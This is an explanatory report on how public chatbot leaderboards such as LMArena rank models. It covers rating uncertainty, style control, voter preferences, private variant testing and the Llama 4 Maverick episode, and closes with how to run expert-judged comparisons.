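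When opponents are evenly matched, a model's margin is roughly 680/√*n* points, where *n* is the number of votes on the model. This gives ±10 for Carbon, which matches the published margin, and ±4 for Argon, slightly less than the published ±5 because the formula ignores the uncertainty in the opponents' ratings. A model that entered the ranking with Arena's minimum of 1,000 votes would have a margin of about ±22 points, nearly as large as the distance from first place to tenth.

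Rankings based on few votes are much less certain. In the December 2025 French-language ranking from LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the leading model had 377 votes and a score of 1518 ±33, so its true position could have been anywhere from 1st to 23rd. Its first place alone was not a good reason to choose it for a French office.

The margin of error for the gap between two models is larger than the margin for either score. If the errors are independent, it is the square root of the sum of the two margins' squares. For Carbon and Argon, that is √(10² + 5²), or about 11 points. Carbon's lead is 7 ± 11 points, so the votes are compatible with anything from an 18-point lead for Carbon to a 4-point lead for Argon.

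Arena summarizes this uncertainty as a "rank spread", the best and worst positions a model could hold given all the models' intervals. It defines a model's best rank as one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and the worst as one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of its own. On the November figures, any of the first four models could be first. Gemini 4 Neon, listed third at 1512 ±8, could be anywhere from first to at least tenth.

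Arena cautiously treats two models as tied if their rank spreads overlap. The intervals for Carbon (1517 to 1537) and Neon (1504 to 1520) overlap slightly, so Arena counts them as tied. A direct test would narrowly put Carbon ahead, though, because the gap is 15 points with a margin of error of about 13. Caution is sensible because a ranking involves thousands of comparisons, and some gaps will look real by chance. Chiang and colleagues also calculated wider intervals meant to cover all the true scores at once. In early 2024, GPT-4 Turbo was clearly first and an older GPT-4 clearly second even with these wider intervals, but Claude 2.1 could have ranked anywhere from 6th to 18th.

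Chiang and colleagues calculated confidence intervals with a method that remains sound in large samples even if the Bradley-Terry formula does not describe the votes exactly. The intervals account only for random error, not for bias in who votes.

### What a single scale assumes

The Bradley-Terry model gives each chatbot one number, which assumes that chatbots have a single order of strength. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C, and by a predictable margin. But preferences can be circular. People might prefer A to B because A is more accurate, B to C because B is clearer, and C to A because C is much friendlier. If the preferred chatbot in each pair wins 60% of the votes, the Bradley-Terry model gives all three the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair instead of 60%.

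The order can also depend on the task. On software questions, Arena (2026) ranks Claude Opus 4.7 (High) fifth and the newer Opus 5.5 (High) ninth, although Opus 5.5 is ahead in the overall ranking. The gap between them is six points in both rankings, so this reversal could easily be chance. The shift is larger for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, a much cheaper model from Xiaomi, which trails Gemini 4 Carbon by 46 points overall but by only 20 on software questions. A company that wants help with software would therefore lose less by choosing MiMo-V2.6-Pro over Gemini 4 Carbon than the overall ranking suggests.

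The web development ranking shows a clearer reversal. 凤凰网 lists Claude Fable 5.2 there at 1822 ±15 and Gemini 4 Carbon at 1769 ±15, so Fable leads by 53 points, well outside the margin of error. In text chat, Carbon leads Fable by 25 points, which also exceeds the margin of about 13. The two rankings used different settings for Fable, which may explain some of the 78-point swing, but probably not all of it.

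An overall score is therefore an average over whatever people happened to ask, and the mix of topics can matter a lot. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70B on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using an automated judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python, but only 53.3% of those on film recommendations. On the rating scale, these results correspond to leads of about 585 and 23 points. With only 30 prompts per topic, both numbers are very rough, but the difference between them is clear. If visitors to a site had mostly asked about films, the two models would have received nearly equal scores.

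The scale also assumes that votes from different times are comparable. In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats that it turns into comparisons. According to Arena, these votes involve longer, harder questions and more programming than its other votes, so the average shifted towards models that do well on such questions. A model's rating can therefore change even if the model stays the same. Two models tested in the same month on the same mix of questions are easier to compare than models whose votes came from different years.

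A leaderboard could publish a separate ranking for each task and kind of user, but each ranking would have fewer votes and wider confidence intervals. A sensible compromise is to use the narrowest ranking that fits the purpose and still has enough votes to distinguish the models being compared. For a software company, that would be the software ranking, which has three million votes.

### How a few votes can change the winner

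In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested how easily rankings like Arena's change when a few votes are removed. They searched for the small set of votes whose removal would change the ranking most. On Chatbot Arena data, removing 0.003% of the votes, or three in every 100,000, was enough to change the leading model.

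Trying every possible combination of votes would take far too long, so checks of this kind normally estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between the top two models. They then remove the votes that do most to keep the leader ahead and fit the ratings again to see whether the order has changed.

A surprising result moves a chatbot's rating more than an expected one. If the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the runner-up will beat a weak opponent 90% of the time, a win pulls its rating up with a force of 0.1 and a loss pulls it down with a force of 0.9. A loss to an equal opponent has a force of 0.5. Removing the runner-up's unexpected losses can therefore lift it past the leader with fewer deletions than removing ordinary losses.

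In a close race, three votes in 100,000 can decide first place. If two models meet in 100,000 decided comparisons and one wins by 50,001 to 49,999, removing three of its wins makes it lose by one vote. With a 20-point rating lead, it would have won by about 52,875 to 47,125, and changing the winner would require removing more than 5,700 of its wins, nearly 6% of all the votes.

The result therefore shows that the top models were nearly tied, as their intervals also show. The ranking still has value, since removing a handful of votes would not lift a model from 200th place to first. Huang and colleagues also chose the votes whose removal would do the most harm, and losing the same number at random would usually not matter. But a new leader's position may depend on a few people's votes, and someone could manipulate first place by influencing very few votes if they were the right ones. The method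 identifies those votes, so a leaderboard's staff could inspect them before announcing a winner.

Huang and colleagues found that rankings from MT-bench, a smaller set of comparisons, were notably more robust. They think this is likely because MT-bench used expert judges and carefully written prompts. Larger gaps between the models would also make the rankings more robust, so the robustness is not by itself evidence that the experts judged better. Replacing people with automated judges did not consistently change how robust the rankings were.

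## Separating accuracy from style and personal taste in the votes

If voters favour long answers, collecting more votes won't remove the advantage this gives to chatbots that write at length. Arena therefore uses an adjustment called style control, which estimates how much length and formatting add to a model's votes and removes that effect from its text rating.

### Taking length out of a rating

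Style control adds one term to the Bradley-Terry model. It works in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds of winning:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + weight × (style of A − style of B)

Suppose chatbot A again wins 60% of its decided votes against chatbot B, a lead of 70 rating points. The log-odds of A winning are the natural logarithm of 60/40, or 0.405. A usually writes longer answers, and by the calculation, length accounts for 0.25 of the 0.405. The remaining 0.155 is A's lead in strength, equal to 27 rating points, so A should win 54% of votes when the two answers are equally long.

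The calculation can separate the effect of length from a chatbot's strength because each chatbot's answers vary in length. If A wins about 54% of votes when its answer is no longer than B's, and more when it is longer, then length probably explains the difference. The calculation estimates the weight for length and every model's strength together, using the votes on all the models. If A's answers were always longer than its rivals' by the same amount, no one could tell from the votes on A whether people liked its answers for their length or for other reasons. The adjustment to A's score would then depend entirely on a weight estimated from votes on other models.

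LMSYS, which ran Chatbot Arena, introduced the method in *Does style matter?* (2024) after wondering why GPT-4o mini ranked so high and Claude so low. It measured length as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, because 20 extra words matter more in a short answer than in a long one. Being longer by one standard deviation on this measure added 0.249 to an answer's log-odds of winning, enough to turn an even contest into a 56% win rate. Lists, headings and bold type each added between 0.019 and 0.031. After the adjustment, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The top two models kept their places.

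*RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that style control has been the default view of Arena's leaderboard since May 2025, and applies the same method to a new experiment. Ten AI agents each trained a chatbot from the same NVIDIA base model, and people then compared these chatbots blind with one another and with NVIDIA's own. The longer answer won 72% of decided votes. NVIDIA's chatbot led the best of the others by 1,182 points to 1,161 before style control, and by 1,095 to 1,094 after it. But with only 795 votes spread over eleven models, chance could easily have produced the original 21-point lead.

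The weights in that experiment were also uncertain. The estimated weight for length was 0.169 in the first round of votes, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 0.370, and 0.394 in the second. Lists had a far larger weight than on Arena in 2024. An organizer should therefore not borrow weights from another site. Arena found that style affected votes differently when chatbots could search the web, and in August 2025 it went back to unadjusted ratings as the default for its search ranking.

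A company with a few hundred votes of its own can't estimate these weights well. It could instead ask both chatbots for answers of similar length and format, but this would test them under instructions its staff may not normally give.

### What the adjustment may remove

The main objection to style control is that an answer can be longer because it contains more useful information. In the example of the positive test, the correct answer was two sentences long and left out the advice to repeat the test. Adding that advice would make the answer longer and better, but style control would attribute part of the improvement to length and subtract it. LMSYS acknowledged this problem when it introduced the method, giving the example that explaining its reasoning step by step can make a chatbot's answer longer and also more likely to be right.

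The French votes that Zilinskas and colleagues analyzed suggest that some of the length people reward is useful. Being one standard deviation longer was associated with 45% higher odds of winning among shorter answers, but only 6% higher odds among answers that were already long. This may be because short answers often leave out something the reader needs, although some readers may simply dislike brief replies.

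There is no evidence that adjusting a ranking for style makes it a better measure of capability, though it may not make it worse. If style were only a bias, removing it should bring the ranking closer to the results of tests that have answer keys. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models that also had a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The unadjusted ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with the index. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation to 0.70, and adjusting for length, vocabulary and sentence structure as well lowered it to 0.64. The formatting adjustment also lowered the correlation in each of seven separate comparisons with capability tests, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

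Votes on Arena also suggest that style control removes some quality. Fradkin and colleagues found that models with higher benchmark scores won more votes, and that about half of this advantage disappeared after accounting for the accuracy and style of their answers. Better models seem to win some of their votes because their answers are more accurate and better presented, and style control would remove part of the benefit from presentation.

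On 27 July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st on Compar:IA's live leaderboard, and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th. Already believing that GPT-5.3 is the better model can't validate the adjustment, because that belief comes from other evidence. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing rankings both with and without style control, as Arena does for text, images, documents and search.

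A model that leads both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings is a safer choice than one that leads only the unadjusted ranking. If a model leads only the unadjusted ranking, a buyer could read some of its winning answers to see whether the extra length would help the people who will use them.

It is even harder to tell which feature of an answer wins the vote. In the French data, bold type was associated with 20% higher odds of winning when the calculation included only formatting, and 11% higher odds when it also included length and language. Long answers tend to contain more bold type, so the calculation has to divide the credit between length and bold type. With length and language included, bold type was associated with 16% higher odds after a single question but only 3% higher odds after several. Perhaps people who spend more time with a chatbot pay less attention to its formatting,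 but users choose whether to continue, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

### The traits that win votes

Voters also respond to traits that are harder to count than length and formatting. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) examined 10,000 English conversations recorded on Arena between June and August 2024. They used an automated judge to decide which answer in each pair showed more of a given trait, such as confidence, and compared its choices with the voters'.

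They gave each trait a strength from −1 to 1. Strength is the agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs in which one answer has more of the trait than the other. For example, if one answer is more structured in 68% of pairs, and voters choose the more structured answer in 62.5% of those pairs, agreement beyond chance is 0.25 and the strength is 0.25 × 0.68 = 0.17. A positive strength means that answers with more of the trait tended to win.

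| Trait of the answer | Strength in Arena votes |
|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.11 |
| More examples | 0.10 |
| More confident statements | 0.10 |
| Ends with a follow-up question | −0.03 |
| Refuses to answer | −0.05 |
| Admits limitations or uncertainty more | −0.05 |
| More avoidant tone | −0.07 |
| More concise | −0.09 |

Formatting scores higher than factual correctness, but this does not mean that voters care more about formatting. In many pairs, both answers are correct, so correctness can't decide the vote. An automated judge also detects headings much more reliably than factual errors, and its mistakes would make correctness look less important than it is.

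Answers that admit uncertainty get slightly fewer votes, which is a concern because a chatbot that doesn't know something ought to say so. But the votes don't prove that the admission is the reason. Chatbots may hedge more when their answers are already weaker in other ways.

Fradkin and colleagues estimated how wording affects votes when answers have the same accuracy and length. An answer with tentative wording would win 47.5% of votes from an average user against the same answer without it, so tentative wording still carries a slight penalty. An answer with assertive wording would win about 49%. This suggests that confident answers won in the earlier analysis partly because they were longer or more accurate, although the two studies defined confidence differently.

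Tone also affects votes. In 2025, Arena experimented with adding emoji and emotional tone to style control, using an automated judge to sort answers into five classes of tone, from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers won 64% of votes against neutral ones. When Arena adjusted for this, Grok-3 fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, with 54% of votes, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. Adjusting for tone in such cases would penalize a chatbot for following instructions.

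Experts also favor longer answers and structured formatting. Findeis and colleagues also analyzed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts and non-experts judged the same 10,000 pairs of answers. The strength of verbosity was about 0.31 among experts and 0.37 among non-experts, and that of structured formatting was about 0.23 and 0.26. Replacing the public with experts would therefore reduce the reward for length and formatting, but most of it would remain.

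### How much accuracy counts

Style control doesn't measure accuracy, so a model's estimated strength includes everything that makes it popular apart from its style. It also assumes that everyone has the same taste in style. Fradkin and colleagues tried to solve both problems in a November 2026 study of 128,317 English-language comparisons from Arena, some from June to August 2024 and the rest from April to July 2025. They fitted a statistical model to 90% of the comparisons and tested its predictions on the other 10%.

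In their model, the value of an answer to a user depends on four things:

- its accuracy, multiplied by how much this user cares about accuracy
- its style, including length, tables, emoji, links and tone, multiplied by her taste for each feature
- the chatbot that wrote it, to capture any appeal that accuracy and style don't explain
- the prompt, because people want different things from different questions.

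If she does not reject both answers, the difference between the two values gives the log-odds that she will choose one over the other.

Accuracy had the largest effect. An answer scored 7 for accuracy won 73% of the time against one scored 3. A user with average tastes would choose a perfect answer over one scored 9 in only 53% of cases, over one scored 5 in 62% and over one scored 1 in 95%.

These estimates also imply that a longer answer can beat a more accurate one. For the average user, raising an answer's score from 7 to 10 adds 0.29 to its log-odds of winning. Making it one standard deviation longer, or very roughly three times as long, adds 0.39. A longer answer scored 7 would therefore narrowly beat a shorter one scored 10, with 52.5% of votes. If the longer answer scored only 3, it would lose, with 29%.

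These findings depend on accuracy scores from a language model, GLM 5.2. Fradkin and colleagues checked the scores by having a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, score a sample of about 2,800 answers. When the scores were grouped into low, middle and high, the two models agreed on an estimated 81% of answers. They agreed much less on the middle group, where Claude Opus 4.8 gave a middle score to only 46% of the answers that GLM 5.2 had placed there. In pairs where neither model scored the two answers as tied, both models favored the same answer 84% of the time.

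Errors by the automated judge can make users seem to care less about accuracy than they do. If GLM 5.2 wrongly marks down a correct answer and a chemist chooses it, the data will show her preferring the less accurate answer. Fradkin and colleagues caution that this may explain part of their estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight.

The 16% also depends on the assumption about how users differ. A version that allowed people to prefer less accurate answers fitted the votes just as well, with 10% of users mildly preferring them. A version with three groups of users predicted the held-out votes better than the main one. It gave 35% of users a weight on accuracy close to zero, 48% about a fifth of the average weight, and 17% more than five times the average. All three versions fit a public in which some people care a great deal about accuracy and others hardly at all, but they give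 different sizes for these groups.

The figure also may not describe a fixed type of person. The researchers treated every vote as if it came from a different user, so they could not tell someone who never cares about accuracy from someone who didn't care that day. The same person might check every number in an answer to a tax question and then choose a story because it made her laugh.

### Best for whom

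Users differ even more in their tastes for style. On average they slightly favour emoji, but an estimated 46% dislike them. Only 9% prefer shorter answers, so a chatbot that writes at length will please most users. Users disagree most about links, and their average preference is close to zero because strong likes and dislikes cancel out.

Fradkin and colleagues used these estimates to ask how much people would gain if each received answers that suited them. They collected answers to 4,916 prompts from ten chatbots and created 1,000 simulated users with varied tastes inferred from the votes. They compared this personalized approach with giving everyone Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer to every prompt, because it had the highest average appeal of the ten.

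Choosing the answer that the average user would like most on each prompt had a predicted win rate of 54% against Gemini. Choosing for each user as well as each prompt raised the rate to 65%. Both rates count a choice of Gemini's own answer as half a win. The chatbots chosen for individual users averaged 63 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines seven tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, while Gemini scored 70.

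People can therefore prefer answers from chatbots that do worse on tests, if those answers suit them. This does not make the weaker chatbots better at reasoning. The method chooses whatever a user is likely to prefer, and for someone who gives accuracy no weight, that may be a wrong answer in an attractive format. For example, if its data showed that the patient with the positive test liked tables and long explanations, it might well choose the 90% answer for her.

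Much of the gain also came from having ten answers to choose from. A chatbot gives a different answer each time, and some suit a user better than others. When the method chose among ten Gemini answers, it still won a predicted 61% of comparisons against a single Gemini answer. In a direct comparison, the choice from ten different chatbots won 55% of the time against the choice from ten Gemini answers, so the variety of chatbots helped, but it accounts for only part of the 65% win rate.

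Generating ten answers to every question would also be slow and expensive. A single chatbot chosen for each user with full knowledge of her tastes, and used for all her questions, won only 55% of the time against Gemini. When her tastes were learned from 40 of her past votes, the chosen chatbot won 53% of the time.

Another option is to tell one chatbot what the user likes. On a subset of 100 prompts, Gemini had a predicted win rate of 68% against its ordinary answers when it was told, for example, that the user preferred tables or concise replies. That figure depends heavily on links, because the calculation counts a link in an answer's favor whether or not it works. If users didn't value links, the win rate would fall to 61%. Still, a person who dislikes a chatbot's style could try adding a sentence of instructions before switching to another chatbot.

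The win rates for these matched answers are predictions, not counts of real votes. They come from the same statistical model that estimated the tastes, and they are based on the assumption that a user's tastes stay the same from one prompt to the next. The chatbots are also old. The exact percentages could well be wrong for current models, but they would have to be very wrong for a single chatbot to suit everyone.

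Gemini was the best of the ten on average, but it was the best choice for only 47% of the simulated users. Grok 4 was best for 16%, DeepSeek V3 for 14% and GPT-4.1 for 11%. Calling Gemini "the best model" would be reasonable if a company had to give all its staff the same chatbot and the staff resembled Arena's visitors, though another model would suit slightly more than half of them better. The phrase also doesn't specify the standard being used, and a hospital's doctors could prefer one chatbot overall even if another were more accurate about dosages.

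A company could also let each employee choose a chatbot. If they all chose the one that suited them best, the average gain over Gemini would be 0.24 in log-odds. That is slightly less than the 0.29 an average user gains when an answer's accuracy rises from 7 to 10.

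## Preventing developers from shaping the ranking

Confidence intervals and style control assume that a developer submits one model and accepts its score. On Arena, however, a developer can test many versions privately before releasing only one. This can raise the published score even if all the versions are equally good.

### How choosing the best score inflates it

Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a chatbot, and with unlimited votes each would score exactly 1400. Each version gets about 1,200 votes, which leaves a standard error of 10 points, or a margin of error of about ±20. The ten scores will typically look something like this:

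1385, 1390, 1393, 1396, 1399, 1401, 1404, 1407, 1410, 1415

The average of the scores is correct, but the developer publishes only the 1415 and so gains 15 points by luck. A single test is as likely to be too low as too high, but the best of ten is too low only if all ten are, a 1 in 1,024 chance.

If a rival has a slightly better chatbot, with a true rating of 1410, and tests it once with the same number of votes, the weaker chatbot will rank higher about two times in three.

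Testing more versions adds little to the gain from luck. The best of 27 equal versions would score about 20 points too high on average, and the best of 50 about 22. The number of votes matters more, because four times as many would halve the gain. Votes cast after the release also reduce it, because the developer could not have used them to choose the version. If the site pools old and new votes, another 1,200 votes would lower the expected score from 1415 to between 1407 and 1408, and another 3,600 would lower it to about 1404.

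Real versions of a model usually differ in quality, so testing them also helps the developer find the one people like best. Arena's technical note *Feedback on Figure 7* argues that this is part of a benchmark's purpose. That is reasonable if the aim is to please voters, and a lead that comes from a real difference in appeal will last as new votes come in. But voters also reward length and tone, so their favourite may not be the version that reasons best.

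### Private tests and unequal access to data

The main evidence on how developers used private testing comes from *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, April 2025). It covers 243 models from 42 developers and draws on about two million Arena comparisons. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models Arena ranks, and the team began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of Cohere's models less often than its rivals.

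Private models appear on Arena under false names, so the researchers asked each one who had made it. By this approximate method they attributed 27 private variants to Meta in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models, and ten to Google between January and March. Meta had another 16 on Arena's ranking for images. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. They could not see the variants' scores, so they could not tell how many points Meta gained by being able to choose among them.

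Researchers submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice, without telling Arena, to test how much chance affects the ranking. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points, so the gap was well within chance, but a developer who published only the higher score would still have gained four places. The researchers also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. That gap slightly exceeds its margin of error of about 34 points, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version.

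Private tests also give developers data. A developer that runs its own model receives every prompt that Arena sends to it. When the researchers tested three variants instead of one, the share of prompts they collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had together received 29.7%. One model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of comparisons on its busiest day, while the highest figure for Reka, a small company, was 3.3%.

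The prompts are valuable because some recur. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. So although Arena has no fixed set of questions to leak, a developer with enough data can anticipate some of what visitors will ask.

Arena had also stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, but officially listed only 47 as retired. These 205 included 80% of the proprietary models and 88% of the open-weight ones, a fairly small difference. A bigger problem is that a retired model's rating reflects only the questions people asked while it was active. In a simulation with four models, retiring one halfway through, as the mix of tasks changed, altered the order of all four.

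### The 112% gain on ArenaHard

Singh and colleagues then tested how much Arena data could help a developer. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena conversations (0%, 30% or 70%). Each copy answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a test made from difficult questions from Arena's visitors, and an automated judge compared its answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

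| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The model's win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, so it went from usually losing to its opponent to roughly matching it. This is a relative gain of 112%, but it doesn't mean the model became more than twice as capable.

The gain was also on the kind of questions the model had practised. The automated judge had no answer key, so the model could have improved partly by learning what Arena's visitors like to read. Accuracy fell slightly on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with an answer key. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a short round of training seldom changes much, so the model may still have become better at some everyday tasks. But the experiment gives no reason to expect a similar gain on other kinds of work.

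### The Llama 4 that Arena ranked

Meta announced Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) promoted one of the models, Maverick, by reporting that "an experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on Arena. The version of Maverick offered for download was a different one.

The experimental version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, was in second place. In a statement on 8 April, reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference." Arena also published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the model. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were consistently long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. With style control, the model dropped to fifth.

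Arena then tested the version Meta had released, Llama-4-Maverick-17B-128E-Instruct. By 12 April it ranked 32nd. TechEdt's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* notes that it was below several older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Meta had called the ranked version experimental from the start. A spokesperson, quoted in *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*, described it as "a chat optimized version we experimented with" and said that Meta tried all kinds of custom variants. In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

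This problem differed from luck among equal versions because Meta had tuned the ranked model to please voters and then released a different one. Despite its low rank, the released Maverick wasn't necessarily a weak model. The Decoder reported that it scored 49 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, one point behind GPT-4o and ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

### Arena's reply

Arena answered *The Leaderboard Illusion* claim by claim, and some of its objections are sound. It pointed out that the two identical models had overlapping confidence intervals, which the paper now reports. It also objected that ArenaHard uses an automated judge instead of human votes, so a 112% gain there does not mean a 112% gain on Arena. ArenaHard's results correlate closely with Arena's rankings, but that might not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena's data.

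The two sides disagreed most about how much private testing raises a score. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena replied that these figures depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the variants' scores. In its own simulation, which used identical models, the gain was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. Simple arithmetic like that in the ten-version example gives about 14. Arena is therefore probably right that luck alone adds little and that new votes remove this gain. But even 11 points can matter among the leading models because their scores are so close.

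Arena and the researchers disagreed about open models' share of the data mostly because they were counting different things. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the researchers of reporting only 8.8%, but the 8.8% covered only fully open-source models. The paper's estimates for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Arena also denied that it favoured large companies or had an unstated policy. It said that it had published rules on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many variants as Arena had room for, and that Cohere had tested nine since January 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI. Cohere had submitted at least some of those nine for the study. In the same reply, Arena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests that its earlier rules had not made this clear.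 Arena also said that it shows the best models most often, whoever makes them, to give visitors a better experience.

### What the rules now require

Arena last updated its rules on 30 April 2026. They meet some of the complaints.

| Complaint in 2025 | Rule in 2026 | Is it met? |
|---|---|---|
| Only some developers knew they could test several variants | All developers may, if Arena has capacity | Yes |
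| Developers can test any number of variants | No fixed limit | No |
| Developers can hide poor scores | Only the developer sees an unreleased model's results | No |
| Lucky votes from private tests inflate scores | The score is preliminary until enough new votes arrive | Mostly |
| The ranked model may differ from the released one | Only publicly available models can be ranked | Mostly |
| Arena retires models without notice | A public list names every retired model | Yes |
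| Large developers receive more data | Leading models still appear more often, and private tests still bring in data | No |

The current rule on preliminary scores is broader than the one Arena proposed in 2025, which would have applied only to developers who tested more than ten models in parallel. But the proposal required 2,000 new votes, while the current rule doesn't specify a number.

The rule on public availability addresses what happened with Llama 4. A ranked model must have downloadable weights, a public programming interface or a widely accessible service. Arena makes an exception for a model that visitors can already use on its own site, if the developer publicly promises to release it within two weeks and confirms in writing that the released version will be identical. If the released version differs, Arena removes the score until it has tested that version. The rule still allows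 a developer to tune a model for votes, as long as the public can use that model.

Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per developer at a time. Arena says it publishes results only for models that people can use. It could still disclose how many variants a developer had tested, without naming or ranking them, so readers could judge how much luck may have raised the developer's score. Private testing can account for a large share of comparisons, since the rules guarantee only that 20% will be between two public models.

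Outsiders also see only part of the data. Arena releases some of its conversations from time to time, and it gives developers the conversations from tests of their unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found that comparisons involving private models were missing from the public datasets.

### Deliberate manipulation of votes

People can also try to change a ranking by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers showed that this is possible at low cost, because a determined voter can often work out which model wrote an answer. When two models have close scores, very few votes may be enough to change their order.

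Arena uses a test to keep out bots, limits the number of votes from each IP address, removes duplicate prompts and looks for suspicious voting patterns. Singh and colleagues warn that Arena may also make manipulation easier by telling developers when testing of their model begins and which alias it has. They did not investigate whether anyone had manipulated the ranking. Outsiders would struggle to find out, because Arena removes suspicious votes before it publishes its data.

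### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Arena had no commercial product when *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared. In September 2025 it began selling AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI developers and other companies detailed analyses based on its visitors' feedback. By June 2026 its revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, according to Constantin (2026) in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*. Customers pay for what they use, so this income is not guaranteed to recur. In October Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

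Arena depends on companies that care a great deal about their rank, so it could be tempted to choose rules that suit its largest customers, even if it never altered a score. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, discuss this conflict of interest mainly in companies such as Scale AI, which sells training data to developers and also ranks their models. They recommend that evaluators disclose their financial ties and that different organisations handle training and evaluation.

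They also show how a ranking could become biased without anyone being dishonest. They trained two copies of a Mistral model, one on answers from GPT-4o and the other on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then had GPT-4o and Claude judge the two copies. Claude preferred the copy trained on its own answers in 60.9% of comparisons, while GPT-4o preferred the Claude-trained copy in only 49.3%. The judges were models standing in for human experts, so the size of the effect may not carry over to people. But Arena creates a similar situation when it gives developers its visitors' conversations and then lets the same kind of visitors rank the models.

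Arena says it is neutral by design, and TechCrunch's *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks* reports that the company calls this "structural neutrality". In October, Arena described itself as a neutral third party, IT之家 reported. The public casts the votes, and Arena publishes its ranking program and some of its data, so outsiders can check part of the calculation. Neither Singh and colleagues nor Bansal and Maini report any evidence that Arena changed a score for a customer. But outsiders cannot check private tests, and Arena still decides which models to show most often, when to retire models and what to publish.

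### What to check before trusting a rank

- **Version:** Is the ranked model the one you would use? Compare the full names and settings. Arena lets developers choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that your version may not have.
- **New votes:** Is the score still preliminary, and how many votes came in after the release?
- **Private tests:** How many variants did the developer try? If it won't say and most of the votes came before the release, a lead of 10 or 20 points could be luck.
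- **Other evidence:** Does the model also do well on tests that have an answer key and don't use prompts from the same site?
- **Money:** Does the publisher of the ranking sell services to the companies it ranks, and how much of its data can outsiders check?

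## Running a comparison judged by experts

A company that runs its own comparison chooses the models, prompts and judges and can publish every result, which avoids several problems with public rankings. Experts can also catch errors that most visitors to a website would miss. But they cost far more than volunteers, and a badly designed comparison can waste their knowledge.

Two studies illustrate the main choices in running such a comparison. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026), sixteen professors of contract law compared short answers to students' questions, some by colleagues and some by chatbots. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, professionals in 44 occupations compared finished pieces of work, such as reports, spreadsheets and slides. Each of these comparisons paired an AI model's work with an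 experienced professional's.

### Choosing the experts and the prompts

The best judges are people who do the work the chatbot will help with. In GDPval, professionals such as nurses and accountants judged tasks from their own occupations. The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years of experience, and 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz.

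Salinas and colleagues invited all 60 professors who had taught from a particular contracts textbook in the previous four years, and sixteen took part. Of the sixteen, 38% taught at the 14 highest-ranked American law schools, compared with 22% of all those invited. They may also have been unusually interested in AI. They knew the study was comparing their colleagues with chatbots. They also appear to be co-authors of the paper, because it lists sixteen law professors from the same number of schools as the judges. They had little obvious reason to want the chatbots to win, but judges with no part in the study would have been safer.

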